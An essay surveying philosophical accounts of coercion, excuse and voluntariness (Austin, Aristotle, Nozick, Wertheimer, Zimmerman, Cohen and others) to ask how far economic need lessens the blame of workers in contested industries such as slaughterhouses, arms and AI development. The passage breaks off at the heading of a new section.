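# Coercion, Economic Need and the Blame of Workers in Ethically Contested Industries

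## What does it mean to say a worker had no choice?

Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists all study how far pressure reduces the blame a person deserves for doing wrong. The question arises for workers in ethically contested industries, which many people consider seriously harmful or wrong, whether or not they are legal. Examples include arms, tobacco, slaughterhouses, fossil fuels, online fraud and the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Workers in these industries often answer criticism by citing economic necessity, meaning that without the job they would face destitution or serious financial hardship. They usually say "I needed the job" or "I had no choice".

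Taken literally, "I had no choice" is almost never true. A worker who turns up for a shift could have stayed away, though the consequences would have been bad and occasionally terrible. She must therefore mean something else, and there are at least four possibilities. She may mean that someone threatened her, or that nobody did but she had no acceptable alternative, that is, no other option, even a worse one, that a person could reasonably be expected to take. She may also mean that, given her situation, taking the job was permissible, or that it was wrong but nobody should blame her for it. The first two claims describe her situation, while the last two are moral judgments that do not follow automatically from that description. For example, a man whose creditors promise to break his legs has been threatened, but it does not follow that he may rob a pensioner to pay them, or that the pensioner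 should not blame him if he does.

The plea of having no choice is easy to dismiss when separate claims are treated as one. In *Moral Decision-Making for a Job Search*, Norman Schultz (2025) lists "I need this job" among the rationalisations people offer for doing legal but immoral work. He points out that an assassin or a human trafficker could say the same, and that for most people the unethical job is probably the best-paid option rather than the only one. The assassin example shows that need cannot make just any work permissible, but not that need never lessens the blame for impermissible work. The remark about other options is a generalisation about the labour market that holds for only some workers.

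### Four workers

How much the plea is worth depends on who makes it, so it helps to have some particular people in view. These four are invented:

- A captive in a fraud compound, a guarded site from which a gang makes its prisoners swindle strangers online. Guards beat him if he misses his targets.
- A slaughterhouse worker with children to support, in a town with one large employer.
- An arms engineer with a mortgage, who has other offers at lower pay.
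- A highly paid researcher at an AI company that she herself thinks dangerous.

Only the captive was threatened in the ordinary sense of the word. The slaughterhouse worker can say that her alternatives were bad, but how bad they were depends on facts that would need checking, such as whether there is a bus to the next town, what unemployment benefit pays, and who would look after the children. The engineer has alternatives but does not like them. The researcher may face no hardship, in which case "I had no choice" is either false or a loose way of saying something else, perhaps that the work would go on without her or that she can do some good where she is.

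The four also differ in what they believe about their work. The researcher thinks her company is dangerous, while the slaughterhouse worker may see nothing wrong with killing animals for food. If that view is mistaken, whether ignorance excuses the worker is a separate question from whether need does, and a worker can have one excuse without the other.

### Justification, excuse and complicity

None of the four needs to deny having caused anything, because a person can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. Culpability means deserving moral blame for an act. It comes in degrees, and a person can play a large causal part in a harm while bearing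 little culpability.

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways a person can admit a deed and still answer the charge. Someone who offers a justification argues that the act was right, or at least permissible in the circumstances. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but argues that it is unfair to hold the agent fully responsible. In Austin's example of killing, a soldier who says that he killed in battle offers a justification, while a man who says that the gun went off by accident offers an excuse.

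Justification and excuse have different consequences for a worker. If feeding her children justifies the slaughterhouse job, she does nothing wrong by staying and has no reason to apologise or keep looking for a way out. If it only excuses her, the work remains wrong, other people have reason to help her stop, and the excuse may no longer hold when her circumstances improve. "I had children to feed" could mean either. Austin found the same ambiguity in "he provoked me", which may mean that I was hardly acting of my own accord or that he deserved it. He also thought the plea of having had no choice was odd, because someone can offer it as an excuse or a justification and yet accept responsibility for what he did. He warned against expecting too much of excuses in general, since few get anybody off completely and they usually only reduce the charge.

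Marcia Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses both clear a person of blame, unlike diplomatic immunity, which only blocks the proceedings, but that philosophers have found it hard to agree on what separates them. The disagreement matters for workers under pressure. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Coercion*, a threat can excuse someone when it breaks her will entirely, or when she does the harm unintentionally or in ignorance. Most people who give in to threats meet none of these conditions, because they weigh their options and choose. The entry therefore concludes that most of them must rely on a justification.

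The captive picks his victims with some care and writes them plausible messages, so he can still make choices and knows what he is doing. By the encyclopedia's account, he must therefore argue that the beatings made it permissible to ruin a stranger. Many people would prefer to say that he wronged the stranger but that nobody should blame him for it. They can say so only if an excuse can cover a deliberate, clear-headed act, which is one of the main points of dispute in the subject.

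A further term is needed because hardly any of these workers is the main author of the harm. Complicity means contributing knowingly to a wrong whose main author is someone else. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin have proposed a formula for how much blame it carries, which a reader's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out as

$$CB = (RF \times BF \times CF) + (RF \times SP)$$

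Here $CB$ is the blame due to the accomplice, $BF$ the badness of the main wrong, $CF$ the size of the contribution and $SP$ the extent to which the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. $RF$, the responsibility factor, depends on how voluntary the contribution was and on what the accomplice knew. Since $RF$ multiplies both terms, the right-hand side equals $RF \times (BF \times CF + SP)$, and a successful plea of no choice lowers $RF$ and so reduces the whole total. Their example is a bank teller who hands over the money at gunpoint. She is complicit because she contributes, but her $RF$ is zero, so she bears no blame.

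The formula shows what a needy worker has to establish, though it can't be used to measure blame because badness has no units. The teller's $RF$ of zero is the extreme case. A worker who has bad alternatives but whose will is intact presumably has an $RF$ above zero. If it is one half, she carries half the blame of a willing colleague in the same post, which may still be a lot if the wrong is enormous. The formula also has no term for whether an accomplice's contribution was, on balance, the right thing to do. The researcher who stays to make her company safer is arguing for a justification, which has to be judged separately. Schultz allows this argument for people senior enough to change something, and adds that it obliges them to leave once they find that they can't.

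The size of a worker's contribution also matters. Schultz would not condemn a munitions firm's receptionist along with those in key roles, partly because the same reasoning would apply to the shop that sells the firm its paper and the postal worker who delivers its mail. This argument does not lessen the blame of the engineer, whose designs the firm sells.

### If the work is not wrong, there is nothing to excuse

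An excuse is an answer to a charge of wrongdoing. If it is fine to make cigarettes, a cigarette worker no more needs an excuse than a baker does, and her poverty is irrelevant. In a contested industry, people disagree about whether the work is wrong. Schultz finds no fault with the owner of a smoke shop, arguing that selling a risky pleasure to adults who understand the risk does not harm them in the relevant sense. Gordon Marino (2010), asked by a member of the public whether it would be moral to keep working for a cigarette company, said no and described the business as one that had killed millions.

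Similar arguments exist over meat, weapons and AI, and each would take a separate inquiry to settle. We can avoid them by granting, for the sake of argument, the critic's premise that all four jobs contribute to a serious wrong. This assumption is least controversial for the captive, since hardly anyone defends swindling people out of their savings. Readers who reject it for one of the other jobs can treat the conclusion as conditional, describing how far need would excuse the worker if the work were seriously wrong.

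After answering "no", Marino added that it would seem immoral for someone like himself, with a good job, to condemn a person for whom the tobacco company was the only decent way to support a family, and so he would "go for degrees of culpability". He thinks the worker deserves less blame, and he also doubts that a comfortable man is in a position to assign it. He could be right about the second point and wrong about the first, because a worker may deserve plenty of blame even if a particular critic has no standing to give it.

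### Aristotle's mixed actions

The classic treatment of acts done under pressure is in Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC, Standard Ebooks edition). Aristotle starts by observing that people praise and blame voluntary acts and pardon, or even pity, involuntary ones. An act is compulsory in the strict sense when its cause lies outside the person and he contributes nothing to it, as when a whirlwind carries him off. No job is compulsory in this sense, because even a worker held captive does the work himself.

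Aristotle then turns to two harder examples. A ship's captain in a storm throws the cargo overboard to save himself and his crew. A tyrant holds a man's parents or children and will kill them unless the man does something disgraceful. Aristotle calls such acts mixed. Nobody would choose them for their own sake, and considered in the abstract they are involuntary. But a person does them at a particular moment, for a purpose he has then, and the movement of his limbs starts in him, so it is up to him whether to act. On balance, Aristotle classes these acts as voluntary. Nielsen, in *Dirtying Aristotle's Hands?*, goes further and argues that "mixed act" is not a category in Aristotle's considered view.

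Some modern writers define voluntary choice differently. Serena Olsaretti, whose definition the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* quotes in its entry on coercion, counts a choice as voluntary unless the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. By that test the captain, choosing between his cargo and drowning, does not act voluntarily. The two views are closer than they look, because Aristotle did not think that calling an act voluntary settled how to judge the person. Olsaretti's definition is more useful for discussing jobs because it can distinguish the slaughterhouse worker from the researcher, while Aristotle's counts both as acting voluntarily.

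Aristotle's captain, who throws goods overboard in a storm, is a poor model for most workers. He throws away only property, and Aristotle says that any sensible person would do the same, so his act is justified and needs no excuse. Roger Crisp's translation, in *Book III*, makes this clearer by calling such acts "worthy of choice" at the time, which is much stronger than the older version's "desired or chosen". A worker in a harmful trade harms other people or their property, so she is closer to the man whom a tyrant orders to do something disgraceful.

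Aristotle gives no single verdict on acts of that sort. People sometimes praise a man for enduring disgrace to secure something great and noble, and they blame him if what he secured was trifling. In other cases they do neither and pardon him, because he did wrong under pressure "too strong for human nature and which no one could bear". Aristotle also holds that no pressure excuses some acts, and that a man should die in the worst of torments sooner than commit them. His example is Alcmaeon, who kills his mother in a play by Euripides and whose reasons for having been "compelled" to do it strike Aristotle as absurd. Aristotle offers no rule for sorting the cases, and says that it is hard to decide which evil to accept and harder still to stick to the decision.

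The pardon matters most to the captive's case. Translators often render the Greek word, *sungnōmē*, as forgiveness or sympathy. Carissa Phillips-Garrett (2017), in *Sungnōmē in Aristotle*, argues that it means excuse, a judgement that the act was wrong but the agent is not to blame for it. The reason is that it is unfair to blame someone for yielding to what no human being could reasonably have resisted. Pity is neither required nor enough. In her example, a judge may pity a son who murders his cruel father and still rightly blame him. If she reads Aristotle correctly, his view allows the verdict that many people want to give on the captive, that he knowingly did wrong but is not to blame.

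Phillips-Garrett adds the condition that the person must have struggled against the pressure before giving way. She takes it from a later passage of the *Ethics* about people overcome by strong pleasures or pains. Applying it to threats is her own step, though a natural one. The condition would disqualify a worker who took the first harmful job available and discovered only afterwards that it had been necessary.

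Aristotle comes closest to the captive's circumstances in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he considers people who do something bad because they face flogging, imprisonment or execution if they refuse. He suggests that they may act willingly, since they could have taken the punishment. But he allows that a person acts under compulsion "in a sense" if the circumstances were not of his own making and the evil he avoids is greater than the evil he does. To use roughly his example, it would be ridiculous to kill a man so as not to lose a game of blind man's buff and then plead necessity. This requirement is stricter than the one about human endurance. A beating may be more than the captive can bear and still be a smaller evil than ruining a family. In that case he fails the comparison of evils, and any excuse he has must come from the limits of what a person can stand.

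Even the gentler test is hard for the slaughterhouse worker to pass. It requires pressure that no one could bear, and a great many people do bear long unemployment, miserable as it is. She has either a justification or a weaker, partial excuse that Aristotle's account of pardon does not describe.

Aristotle gives the engineer and the researcher less of an excuse. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he considers the argument that pleasant and noble things compel us too, since they act on us from outside. He rejects it because everyone does everything for the sake of such things, so every act would be compulsory. He also thinks it is absurd to take credit for one's fine acts but blame one's shameful ones on external attractions, and a large salary is such an attraction. The *Eudemian Ethics* treats compulsion as a matter of degree. A man acts under more compulsion when he is avoiding pain than when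 he is seeking enjoyment, and more when the pain is violent than when it is mild. The researcher's pay looks like enjoyment on any view. The engineer is harder to place. If he took one of his other offers, he would lose income he has built a life around, and he might lose the house. Whether he is avoiding a pain or holding on to a gain depends on the baseline we choose.

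## Is economic need a form of coercion?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced baselines into the debate in his 1969 essay *Coercion*, and the debate still uses the essay's framework. Nozick asked exactly what has to be true for one person to coerce another. The answer matters to workers in contested industries because they can shift blame to an employer who coerced them into the job. If nobody coerced the slaughterhouse worker, her plea has to rest on something else.

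We can compare the rival accounts by applying them all to one job offer. Suppose the slaughterhouse manager offers the worker a place on the killing line at a low wage. Her savings are gone, and if she refuses she will soon be unable to pay the rent. There are better jobs in the next town, but the bus there no longer runs. Perhaps the bus company dropped the route because too few people used it. Or perhaps the slaughterhouse paid the bus company to drop it, so that local people would have to accept its wages. Her options are the same either way, and she may not know which explanation is true.

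### Nozick's conditions

Nozick began with a definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and amended it whenever he found a counterexample. A university teaching handout, *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), reconstructs the result as seven conditions. The captive in the fraud compound meets them all when he obeys the gang because he fears a beating:

1. The gang threatens to do something to him if he refuses, and knows that it is threatening him.
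2. The threatened beating makes refusing a substantially worse option than it was before.
3. Part of the gang's reason for deciding to beat him if he refuses is that this makes refusing worse for him. Hart and Honoré had required that the coercer want the victim to comply. Nozick objected with the case of researchers who stage a robbery to study how people react and don't care whether the victim pays. If he pays out of fear, they have still coerced him.
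4. He does not refuse. A captive who refuses and takes the beating has received a threat, but the gang has not coerced him into anything.
5. Part of his reason for obeying is to avoid the beating or make it less likely. Someone who obeys a threat only because he would hate to upset the person making it does not act under coercion.
6. He knows that the gang has threatened him. A man who mistakes a gunman's threat for a warning about falling rocks, and stands still, is only being careful.
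7. He would be worse off refusing and taking the beating than obeying. Nozick added this because of a man who says that he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word. You stop because talking would be pointless, but you would not have suffered by going on.

The coercer's reasons also separate threats from warnings, a distinction that comes up often at work. An employer might announce that he will close the plant if his staff vote for a union. If he would rather stay open and plans to close only to deter them, he is threatening them. If he would close after such a vote anyway and tells them only to inform them, he is warning them. The handout treats one mixed case as disputed, in which he would close anyway but makes the announcement to influence the vote.

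### Threats, offers and the baseline

The slaughterhouse manager says he will pay the worker only if she takes the job, which does not sound like a threat. But anyone can reword an offer as a threat, since "work for me and I will pay you" implies "refuse and I will leave you without a wage". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life".

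The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with her baseline, meaning her situation without the proposal. A robber makes a threat because his victim would not normally be hurt for keeping her purse. The worker already had no wage before the manager spoke, so his proposal is an offer.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two readings give different answers in his best-known example. An owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if, and only if, the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave can now avoid a beating, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating or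 owning him. A slave who does the task seems plainly coerced, so the moral baseline gives the better answer here.

The moral baseline does not always determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. In another of Nozick's examples, a dealer who normally sells an addict his dose for $20 demands that the addict also perform some disagreeable task. Morality presumably requires the dealer to sell him nothing, so by the moral baseline the proposal is an offer, but Nozick considered it a threat. His rule was that when the two baselines conflict, we should use the one that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the world in which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the one in which he gets his dose on the old terms.

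The rule is doubtful. Harry Frankfurt, who thinks that a proposal coerces only if it overpowers the victim's will, objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected but only makes them a poorer offer. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that it would be absurd if they always mattered, because workers would presumably like to be paid for nothing, and so every employer who expects work in return would be making a coercive threat.

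Under Nozick's rule, whether the slaughterhouse manager has made the worker an offer or a threat depends on why the bus stopped running. If the route failed for lack of passengers, the manager took nothing from her, and his proposal is an offer unless he already owed her a living. If the slaughterhouse wrongfully stopped the bus, she would have been travelling to a better job had it acted as morality required. She would prefer that situation, and "take this job or stay poor" leaves her worse off than she would be in it, so the proposal is arguably a threat.

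The baseline also explains why a worker who needs to keep her job may have a better claim to have acted under coercion than an equally poor neighbour who needs to get one. Suppose she already works in the packing room, and the manager tells her to move to the killing line or leave. She expected to go on packing, so he is threatening her compared with what usually happens. Whether he is threatening her on the moral baseline depends on whether her contract lets him move her. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives two clear cases: "sleep with me or I will fire you" is an illegitimate proposal, while "fulfil your duties or I will fire you" is a legitimate one.

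### Wertheimer's two-part test

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is the standard work on the subject, uses a moral baseline. On his view, a proposal is coercive when the proposer threatens to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

*Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett, 2018) adapts a pair of cases from Wertheimer that show why the first test appeals to people. A private pharmacist charges a patient a fair $50 for medicine he urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to supply the same medicine free, refuses to hand it over without a $50 bribe. Both patients pay the same sum for the same reason, but only the one who paid the bribe could demand his money back on the ground that he was coerced. The relevant difference seems to be that he already had a right to the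 medicine.

The slaughterhouse worker has no such right to the manager's money, so if the bus route failed by itself, he does not coerce her. To show that he does, she would have to show that he has a duty to offer better terms. Garnett doubts that employers generally have this duty, since some would go out of business if they offered better terms and others may owe their help first to people who are even poorer. On Wertheimer's account, the government's failure in its duty to support her would not make the manager's offer coercive, because the test is whether the person making the proposal would wrong her.

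If the slaughterhouse paid to have the bus stopped, whether she was coerced depends on whether that violated her rights. Paying a private firm to drop a loss-making route is shabby, but it may be within the slaughterhouse's rights. Bribing a transport official to do it would give her a much stronger complaint, because she should have had the bus and the manager is using its absence to get her to work for him.

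The second test is a bigger obstacle to using coercion as an excuse, because what counts as a reasonable choice depends on what the person has to do to escape the threat. A threatened beating can leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract and still not excuse murder. Kiener states the requirement in terms of moral entitlement. On his account, a person may be entitled to damage a car to save his arm, but not to kill somebody to save his flowers. The worker might therefore have no reasonable choice but to accept a filthy, badly paid job, and still have a reasonable choice about whether to take part in a serious wrong.

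On this account, we can't establish that someone coerced her into doing wrong until we have decided whether she was entitled to give in, which is what her critics wanted to know. The claim "He coerced me" already includes the judgment that she was entitled to give in, so it can't serve as separate evidence for that judgment.

### Zimmerman on coercive offers

Wertheimer and most other writers on coercion hold that only threats coerce. Stevens argues in *Coercive Offers* that coercion does not require a threat. Some examples support his view. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if, and only if, the child's penniless mother sleeps with him. The millionaire did not make the child ill and he proposes to improve the mother's situation, yet many people would say that he coerces her.

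In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) develops an account of coercion specifically for jobs. He wanted a definition that does not mention rights. Socialists and defenders of the free market have long argued about whether employers coerce workers, and both sides thought they were arguing about freedom. If coercion required a violation of rights, they would first have to settle whether capitalism is just, and by then the original question would no longer interest anyone.

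In the slave case, Zimmerman concedes that the owner makes a genuine offer, since the slave is glad of the chance to avoid a beating. The offer is still coercive because the slave would strongly prefer a different starting point, freedom, and the owner keeps him from it. By this definition, a wage offer is coercive only if the employers are preventing the workers from having an alternative that they would strongly prefer and that is technologically and economically feasible.

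He tests this on an island with two factories. The owner of one kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him a dreadful job as the alternative to starving. The other owner happens to find him first and makes the same offer. Both take advantage of his misfortune, but in Zimmerman's view only the kidnapper coerces him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with an employer who keeps a destitute islander at his mercy by preventing boat-building.

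In the slaughterhouse worker's case, the bus corresponds to the boat. If the company paid to stop the bus, the manager's offer is coercive, whether or not the payment violated anybody's rights. He could not defend the offer by saying that the company would lose staff and money if the service came back, because Zimmerman rejects that defence from people who actively block an alternative. A new owner who kept up the payments would also be coercing her, just as a slave-owner coerces slaves he bought from someone else. But if the route closed for lack of passengers, the company is merely the only employer she can reach. Zimmerman compares a seller who corners the market in penicillin, and so coerces his sick customers, with one who is left with the only stock after an accident and charges the same outrageous price. The second seller exploits his customers without coercing them.

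One difficulty with the definition is whether intention matters. Zimmerman describes two prosecutors who each charge a man with trafficking heroin and then offer to let him plead guilty to possession. The first believes in the charge, while the second knows that it is weak and brought it to frighten him. Zimmerman thinks that only the second makes a coercive offer, though he is unsure whether intention always matters. It is hard to say whether the slaughterhouse's job offer would be coercive if it had the bus stopped to clear the road for its lorries and only later noticed how useful this was for recruitment.

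It can also be hard to distinguish preventing something from failing to help. When a conglomerate decided to close a steel plant in Youngstown, Ohio, a group of workers and local supporters tried to buy it. A feasibility study found that the plant was essentially viable, but nobody would lend them the capital. Zimmerman leaves open whether the lenders prevented an alternative or only declined to assist one. Many real cases of having nowhere else to work are similarly unclear. Companies lobby, buy land, resist unions and decide where to invest, but few do anything that so plainly prevents workers from going elsewhere.

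### Bargaining power and other people's wills

Joan McGregor denies that the history matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her account, coercion depends on the balance of power between the two sides. The weaker party depends on the stronger, for example because there is nobody else to deal with, and the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers some serious evil, such as loss of life, health or security. The stronger party coerces the weaker if it takes advantage of this position. The manager is the only person who can keep the worker in her home, and he uses this to hire her cheaply, so on McGregor's view he coerces her no matter why the bus stopped. Presumably he would not be coercing her if he paid her well. Her account therefore makes coercion depend on whether he takes advantage of the worker's weak position, which is what most philosophers mean by exploitation.

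Garnett thinks that the two sides have been using one word for two ideas. One picks out a wrong, and for this he accepts a moralised account close to Wertheimer's. The other picks out a way in which a life can go badly, by being under the control of someone else's will. A person is subject to another's will in this sense, when the other works on her options and not on her body or her desires, if three things are true:

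- She acts because she believes that it is her only way of avoiding something bad enough to pass a certain threshold.
- The other person has deliberately got her to act, by helping to make that belief true or by getting her to hold it falsely.
- His reasons for wanting her to act are not simply the reasons that move her.

Garnett applies this to a worker who owns nothing and must choose between starvation and a hazardous job at very low wages. The employer did not make her poor, but by making the offer he helps make working for him her only way to avoid starving. He makes the offer for profit, and she accepts it to eat, so he coerces her in Garnett's second sense. The slaughterhouse manager also coerces the worker in this sense, regardless of who stopped the bus, provided that losing her home is bad enough to pass the threshold.

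Higher pay would not free a worker from the employer's will. Garnett says that if a rich man buys a starving man's kidney for a million dollars, it is hard to maintain that the buyer exploits the seller, but the seller still had no choice except to do as the buyer wished. A rival offer would make a difference, because a worker with two acceptable jobs to choose from is not under either employer's will.

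On Garnett's account, a manager who offers a desperate woman work coerces her, while one who ignores her does not. This may seem perverse, but Garnett can answer that her life probably goes better with the job, and that being subject to the manager's will is one drawback to weigh against the gains. This answer, however, limits the use the worker can make of his account. Garnett warns against assuming that coercion in this sense excuses an act. Like Wertheimer, he holds that coercion bears on blame only if the pressure makes the act permissible or at least less gravely wrong. Critics can therefore accept the worker's true complaint that she lives at the manager's command and still blame her for the work.

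Zimmerman's definition does not excuse the worker either. He thinks it natural to say that a man who kills under threat was coerced but had an obligation to resist. Kiener notes that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they need a further value judgement to explain when coercion excuses someone. So philosophers have to decide what the worker was entitled to do, either before they can call her coerced, if their definition includes moral terms, or afterwards, if it does not.

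### Exploitation and the earlier act

The main objection to the view that offers can be coercive is that it misidentifies the coercive act. If the slaughterhouse stopped the bus, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would locate any coercion in that act. The manager's later offer only exploits the result. On this view, the dispute with Zimmerman may be mostly about words, since both sides agree that the company did something worse than an employer who merely found the worker stranded.

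However, stopping the bus came with no demand on the worker, so on Nozick's conditions nobody coerced her at that point. The reply therefore needs a broader notion of coercion, one that includes blocking people's way as well as threatening them. Some theorists defend such a notion on the ground that locks and threats often serve the same purpose, as they do in a prison.

Most accounts define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can leave the person better off than before. *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* argues that familiar rules against harming and coercing people cannot fully explain why it is wrong. Some legal systems also treat it separately. Niezna (2024), in *Consent to Labour Exploitation*, cites a Swedish offence called usury, which covers anyone who uses another person's distress or dependence to obtain a manifestly disproportionate benefit. The offence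 requires no threat and carries up to two years in prison.

Niezna defines labour exploitation as abusing a worker's vulnerability to offer conditions well below acceptable standards. She distinguishes it from coercion, which creates the vulnerability. She thinks that respecting workers means admitting that they can and often do agree to be exploited, and she rejects the claim by some British police forces that "nobody can agree to being exploited". Workers' consent is necessary for the arrangement to be legitimate, but the terms must also be fair and respect their dignity. With Guy Davidov, she has proposed a continuum of consent, from free and enthusiastic choice to coercion that leaves no acceptable alternative.

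A continuum suits the question of blame better than a verdict of coerced or not coerced, because culpability also comes in degrees. But Niezna asks whether a worker's consent makes her employer's treatment of her acceptable, which is a different question from whether it makes her answerable for what the work does to others. If the manager has exploited the slaughterhouse worker disgracefully, she has a complaint against him, but that does not by itself give her an answer to someone who objects to what she does on the killing line.

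The same gap limits how far the defence of sweatshops applies to workers in contested industries. Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, argues that a choice from bad options still deserves respect. A kidnapper who asks his prisoner to choose between two meals wrongs her further if he then serves her the other one. Zwolinski concludes that outsiders should not take sweatshop jobs away from people who have chosen them. He restricts the argument to choices that mainly affect the chooser, so it does not protect a believer whose religion tells him to murder. It covers a sweatshop seamstress who risks her own health, but it does not cover people who do slaughterhouse work or online fraud if that work seriously wrongs others.

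### Forced by nobody

All these accounts, except perhaps the broadest uses of the word, require a coercer. The worker whose bus route failed for lack of passengers may not have one. Zimmerman grants that a man washed up on the island by a storm would be just as unable to look for better work as the man the factory owner kidnapped. Being stranded by a storm rather than a person bears on whether he was coerced, but it doesn't improve his options. Garnett likewise treats being forced to act as only one ingredient of coercion, and as bad in itself even when no other person caused it.

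A worker whom nobody coerced may therefore still not have chosen freely. Nozick rejected this inference in 1974, arguing that someone who must work or starve works voluntarily as long as everyone else acted within their rights. G. A. Cohen and Serena Olsaretti argued instead that a lack of acceptable alternatives can be enough to make a choice forced or involuntary.

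## When does a lack of alternatives make a job a forced choice?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that limited options make a choice non-voluntary only if other people limited them by doing something they had no right to do. His claim about the person who must work or starve follows from this general rule.

Nozick imagines a marriage market in which twenty-six men and twenty-six women all want to marry, and the members of each sex agree on how to rank the other. The top-ranked man and woman marry each other. The second-ranked man would have preferred the top-ranked woman, but she is taken, so he marries the second-ranked woman, and so on down to the last two, who can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick concluded that these two marry voluntarily, because everyone ranked above them was entitled to choose as they did.

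Hirose's review of Serena Olsaretti's *Liberty, Desert, and the Market* sets out the same reasoning for an employer and a worker. On this reasoning, an employer who acts within his rights does not infringe the worker's rights, so he does not make her unfree. Because she has not been made unfree, she acts voluntarily. Olsaretti rejects the last step. She asks us to imagine Daisy, who wants to leave a city in the middle of a desert but stays because she would die on the journey. Nobody prevents Daisy from leaving, so she is free to go, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives contentedly in a city behind a fence she could not cross. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

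G. A. Cohen objects more directly that if Nozick is right, a justly imprisoned man is not forced to be in prison, which is absurd. A defender of Nozick might reply that a prisoner behind a locked door is not choosing anything. But suppose a court justly sentences an offender to pick up litter and will jail him if he refuses. He is forced to pick up the litter, whether or not the sentence is just.

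Nozick's view also gives odd results when used to assess blame. It implies that the slaughterhouse worker takes the job voluntarily if her bus route closed for lack of passengers, but non-voluntarily if the company wrongfully stopped the bus. Her options and her reason for taking the job are the same in both cases. The difference may affect how much blame the company shares, but it is hard to see why it should affect her blame. *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) makes a related criticism of libertarians who define voluntary exchange as non-coercive, because they build a moral verdict into the word "coercion", as Wertheimer does.

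### Ten people and one key

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen asked whether Marxists are right that workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour power, that is, to work for wages. On his account, a person is forced to do something when she has no reasonable or acceptable alternative, even if she has other alternatives. Bryan (2022) explains in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that Cohen counts an alternative as unacceptable if it is both worse than what she does and "particularly bad". Moving from a very high salary to a good one, for example, is worse but not particularly bad. If a job is so dreadful that unemployment would be no worse, the prospect of unemployment does not force anyone to take it.

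Cohen, a Marxist, argued that most individual workers are not forced to remain workers. He imagined ten people locked in a room with one heavy key. Any of them could, with some effort, pick up the key and leave, but the door lets out only one person and then shuts for good. If nobody tries, each of the ten is free to leave, since nobody would get in his way. But they cannot all leave, and each is free to go only as long as the others stay. Cohen called this condition collective unfreedom. He thought British workers were in a similar position, and pointed to immigrants who had arrived with very little and gone on to own small shops. Since there were more such ways out of the working class than workers trying to use them, each worker was free to leave it, even though most had to stay.

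Suppose a slaughterhouse employs 300 people, and other employers nearby have ten vacancies that any of them could fill. If nobody applies, each of the 300 could leave, so none can truthfully say she has no other job to go to. If they all apply, 290 will be turned down, and those 290 have a much stronger claim to have no alternative. So whether a worker is forced to stay can depend on what her colleagues do. Having applied also helps her case, because the rejection is evidence that she could not leave.

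George Brenkert challenged Cohen's inference from the number of exits to the freedom of each worker, and Cohen (1985) restated and defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* The inference holds in the locked-room example because Cohen stipulates that everybody there can lift the key. In a real labour market, it needs evidence that a particular worker could use a particular exit, since a person who can't borrow the money for stock can't make use of an empty shop.

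A claim that someone is forced to work should also specify a time span. A worker who could save enough to leave in three years is forced to sell her labour this month, but not for the rest of her life. "I had no choice" might be true of her decision to start at a slaughterhouse, but not of her decision to stay there five years later.

We can also judge a choice over too short a period. In *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), Colburn discusses a heavy drinker who gives up because he would otherwise die young. Colburn counts the decision as voluntary because one more drink would probably not kill the man, and he holds that a long-term choice is non-voluntary only if the part of it made now is non-voluntary. If we reasoned the same way about single shifts, hardly anyone would count as forced to go to work, since missing one day rarely ruins a person, though losing the job might. For employment,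 a more sensible period is the time the worker would need to find other work.

Ehring (1989), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, denies that Cohen has shown individual workers to be unforced. He imagines a prison whose inmates can leave for six months if they work hard and save. An inmate who does well outside and wins a lottery never has to come back, but the others return to prison and must work and save for another year before they can try again. Staying in prison has a utility of 10. Permanent release has a utility of 50, and the chance of achieving it is 5 per cent. Going out and having to return has a utility of 5. The expected utility of trying is therefore

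$$0.05 \times 50 + 0.95 \times 5 = 7.25$$

In Ehring's example, inmates can try to leave prison, but very few will ever get out for good. Trying and failing is worse than staying, but we can suppose that it is not particularly bad. By Cohen's test, the inmates are not forced to stay, yet Ehring thinks that in an important sense they are forced to remain prisoners. The same goes for a worker who could open a shop but would probably have to close it and return to wage work. Ehring concludes that being forced is a matter of degree, and that the question of whether workers are forced to sell their labour has no definite answer.

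Cohen also reports a referee's example about risk. An alternative offers an 80 per cent chance of a utility of 5 and a 20 per cent chance of a utility of 1, where anything below 4 is a disaster. Its expected utility is 4.2, which is just good enough, but the referee suggested that it is too risky to attempt. A worker who thinks of resigning before she has found another job may be in this position. She will probably find one, but if she doesn't, she will lose her home. Cohen assesses options by their expected utility, and by that standard resigning would be acceptable. The referee's view seems better for someone with children and no savings, because she can't repeat the gamble until the results average out.

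### Acting because there is no alternative

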